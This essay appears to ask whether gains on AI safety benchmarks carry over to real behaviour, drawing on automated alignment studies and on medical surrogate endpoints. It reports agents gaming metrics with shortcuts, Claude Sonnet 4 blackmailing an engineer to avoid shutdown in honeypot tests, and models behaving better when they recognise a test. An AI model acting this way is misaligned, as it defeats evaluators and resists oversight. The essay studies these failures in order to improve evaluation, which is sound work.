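In their April 2026 study of weak-to-strong training, Wen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels it closed. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days.

Some of that carried over to other tasks. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about double the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. The 0.5-point gain in the production-scale trial mentioned earlier is only weak evidence against transfer, because the researchers tried a single method.

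The agents also found shortcuts. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and used that answer. On coding, an agent grouped solutions by which model had written them and worked out which groups were more often right. Wen and colleagues disqualified the shortcuts they detected, but they warn that methods of this kind also passed their out-of-distribution tests. Those tests used harder problems that evidently shared the same patterns, so a harder test set doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut.

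The August 2026 study gives the best evidence that metric gains can transfer. Its leading methods beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks and in most Petri audits, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

But those methods had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues also had a team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams, which each optimised a different benchmark and together trained and scored 453 methods. Each team improved its own benchmark, but on the benchmarks it hadn't optimised, the average change for its winning method was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

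A model can score higher on several benchmarks without being safer. In an extra run on sycophancy, agents could train only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The winning method beat the original run's winner on the optimised benchmarks but did worse in the Petri audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the novel method matched the original on the benchmarks and was far safer in the audit. Each case compares only two methods, so these results don't establish how often benchmark and audit rankings disagree.

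Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied what happens when training data resembles the test. Their tests were *honeypots*, fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well cut this to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

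These gains did not carry over to separate automated audits. Training on a quite different dataset, in which Claude advises users on their own ethical dilemmas, produced the same honeypot improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and better audit results. Kutasov and colleagues consider the test-like training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

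All three studies checked one measurement against another. None measured how often the models caused harm in real use, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The share of metric gains that carry over to deployment is still unknown.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival.

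Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. It randomised only patients whose irregular heartbeats had already responded to one of the drugs, so the metric had improved in every patient. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) found that 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. A larger sample or a stricter test of the drugs' effect on heart rhythm would only have strengthened the evidence that they suppressed irregular heartbeats.

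The same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A valid surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome. This means that once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurements, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome.

For a safety metric, this means that two models with the same score should behave equally well in deployment, no matter how their developers trained them. The honeypot tests fail this criterion if the target is behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on similar scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 both had blackmail rates near zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often in situations unlike its training.

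Prentice's criterion is hard to verify, so researchers now usually compare treatment effects across many trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains why a correlation among patients isn't enough. In breast cancer, patients whose tumours disappeared after drug treatment had less than half the risk of relapse, progression or death of other patients. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on that risk. In the two-effect model, that corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.17.

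One explanation is that patients with milder disease do better on both measures, whichever treatment they receive. Similarly, a carefully trained model may score well on a benchmark and behave well in deployment, but raising another model's benchmark score won't necessarily make it safer.

The link can also weaken after researchers have established it. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatments' effects on the time before the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in their effects on survival across 10 early trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments became available for patients whose disease had worsened, so the first treatment had less influence on survival. A developer could similarly weaken the link by relaxing other safeguards for models that score well.

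Cancer drugs also provide a real carry-over rate. The US Food and Drug Administration can grant *accelerated approval* based on a surrogate and require a confirmatory trial later. The American Association for Cancer Research reported in 2024 that 43% of the 46 cancer drugs approved this way between 2013 and 2017 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. Seven of the 46 were still awaiting a final decision, according to the Oncology Nursing News article *Less than half of recently approved cancer drugs show a clinical benefit*, so the eventual figure may be higher. Nothing suggests that safety metrics have the same rate, but the 40% in the opening example isn't unusually pessimistic.

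### Checking the link

An audit of whether candidates improve the target as well as the metric is useful only if those that exploit the metric tend to fail the audit. Suppose 40% of the candidates that pass confirmation improve the target. If the audit passes 80% of these and 20% of the rest, about 73% of the candidates that pass the audit improve the target. If the audit shares the metric's flaw and passes 80% of both groups, the share stays at 40%.

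The easiest check to add is a held-out *measure of a different kind*. For prompt injection, Chen and colleagues optimised for ordinary text benchmarks and held out an agentic benchmark in which the model uses tools. For power seeking, they held out other games from the same benchmark, which is a weaker check because any flaw in the benchmark's design is likely to affect both sets. Even very different tests can share a weakness, such as rewarding refusals or using the same biased AI judge.

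*Audits kept out of selection* can test for behaviour that no benchmark covers. Petri's auditor generates new scenarios, so a method can't pass just by fitting a known format. Auditing methods from across the leaderboard also shows whether safety keeps improving as leaderboard scores rise. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1, so most of the improvement came by the middle of the leaderboard, as it did on deception.

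Like a holdout, an audit can miss rare failures, and it can also miss situations the auditor doesn't think of. A model might also behave better because it recognises the audit as a test. In the larger runs, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made models more likely to recognise that they were being tested, but this check catches only recognition that its judge can detect.

An experimenter can estimate carry-over directly from *past interventions* by estimating $\rho$ across changes that have both a measured metric gain and a good measure of the target. Tripuraneni and colleagues did this with 307 product tests from a recommendation system. Their best combination of short-term metrics had an estimated correlation of 0.30 with the true long-term effect, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric. Under their normal model, a correlation of 0.30 means the measured short-term effect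 and the true long-term effect have the same sign about 60% of the time.

Shared noise can make the link between the metric and the audit look stronger than it is. In one synthetic example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the correlation is 0.2 between the true effects but about 0.53 between the measured effects, because the measurement errors are also correlated. They fit a model that separates the correlation in the true effects from the correlation in the errors. In a safety sweep, using different judges and different sampled answers for the metric and the audit would also reduce the problem.

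With an estimate of $\rho$, the experimenter can calculate how large a metric gain must be before a target gain is likely. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, describe the medical version, called the *surrogate threshold effect*. In the two-effect model, if the average candidate doesn't change the target, a candidate has a 95% chance of improving it when

$$m \ge \frac{1.645\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}.$$

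The threshold is 0.8 standard deviations for $\rho$ = 0.9, 2.2 for $\rho$ = 0.6 and 5.2 for $\rho$ = 0.3. At $\rho$ = 0.3, even the best of 1,000 candidates would usually be below the threshold.

This approach's main weakness is its assumption that new interventions resemble old ones. Agents that optimise a metric may find ways to raise it that no earlier researcher tried, and the colorectal cancer example shows how much the link between a metric and the outcome it stands for can change even without such optimisation. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few past cases. If 8 of 20 earlier metric gains carried over, the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 60%. The sample should include high-scoring methods because they are the most likely to exploit the metric.

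*Deployment data* measure the target most directly, but serious failures may be rare. If the incumbent fails seriously in one conversation in 100,000, an experiment needs nearly 4 million conversations with each model to have 80% power to detect a candidate that halves this rate. Someone also has to recognise the failures, which is difficult when they are successful deceptions. By the time the data arrive, users have already been exposed to any harm.

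Follow-up after release also protects users only if someone acts on the results. The regulator converted 63% of the 46 cancer drugs to regular approval, although only 43% of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit.
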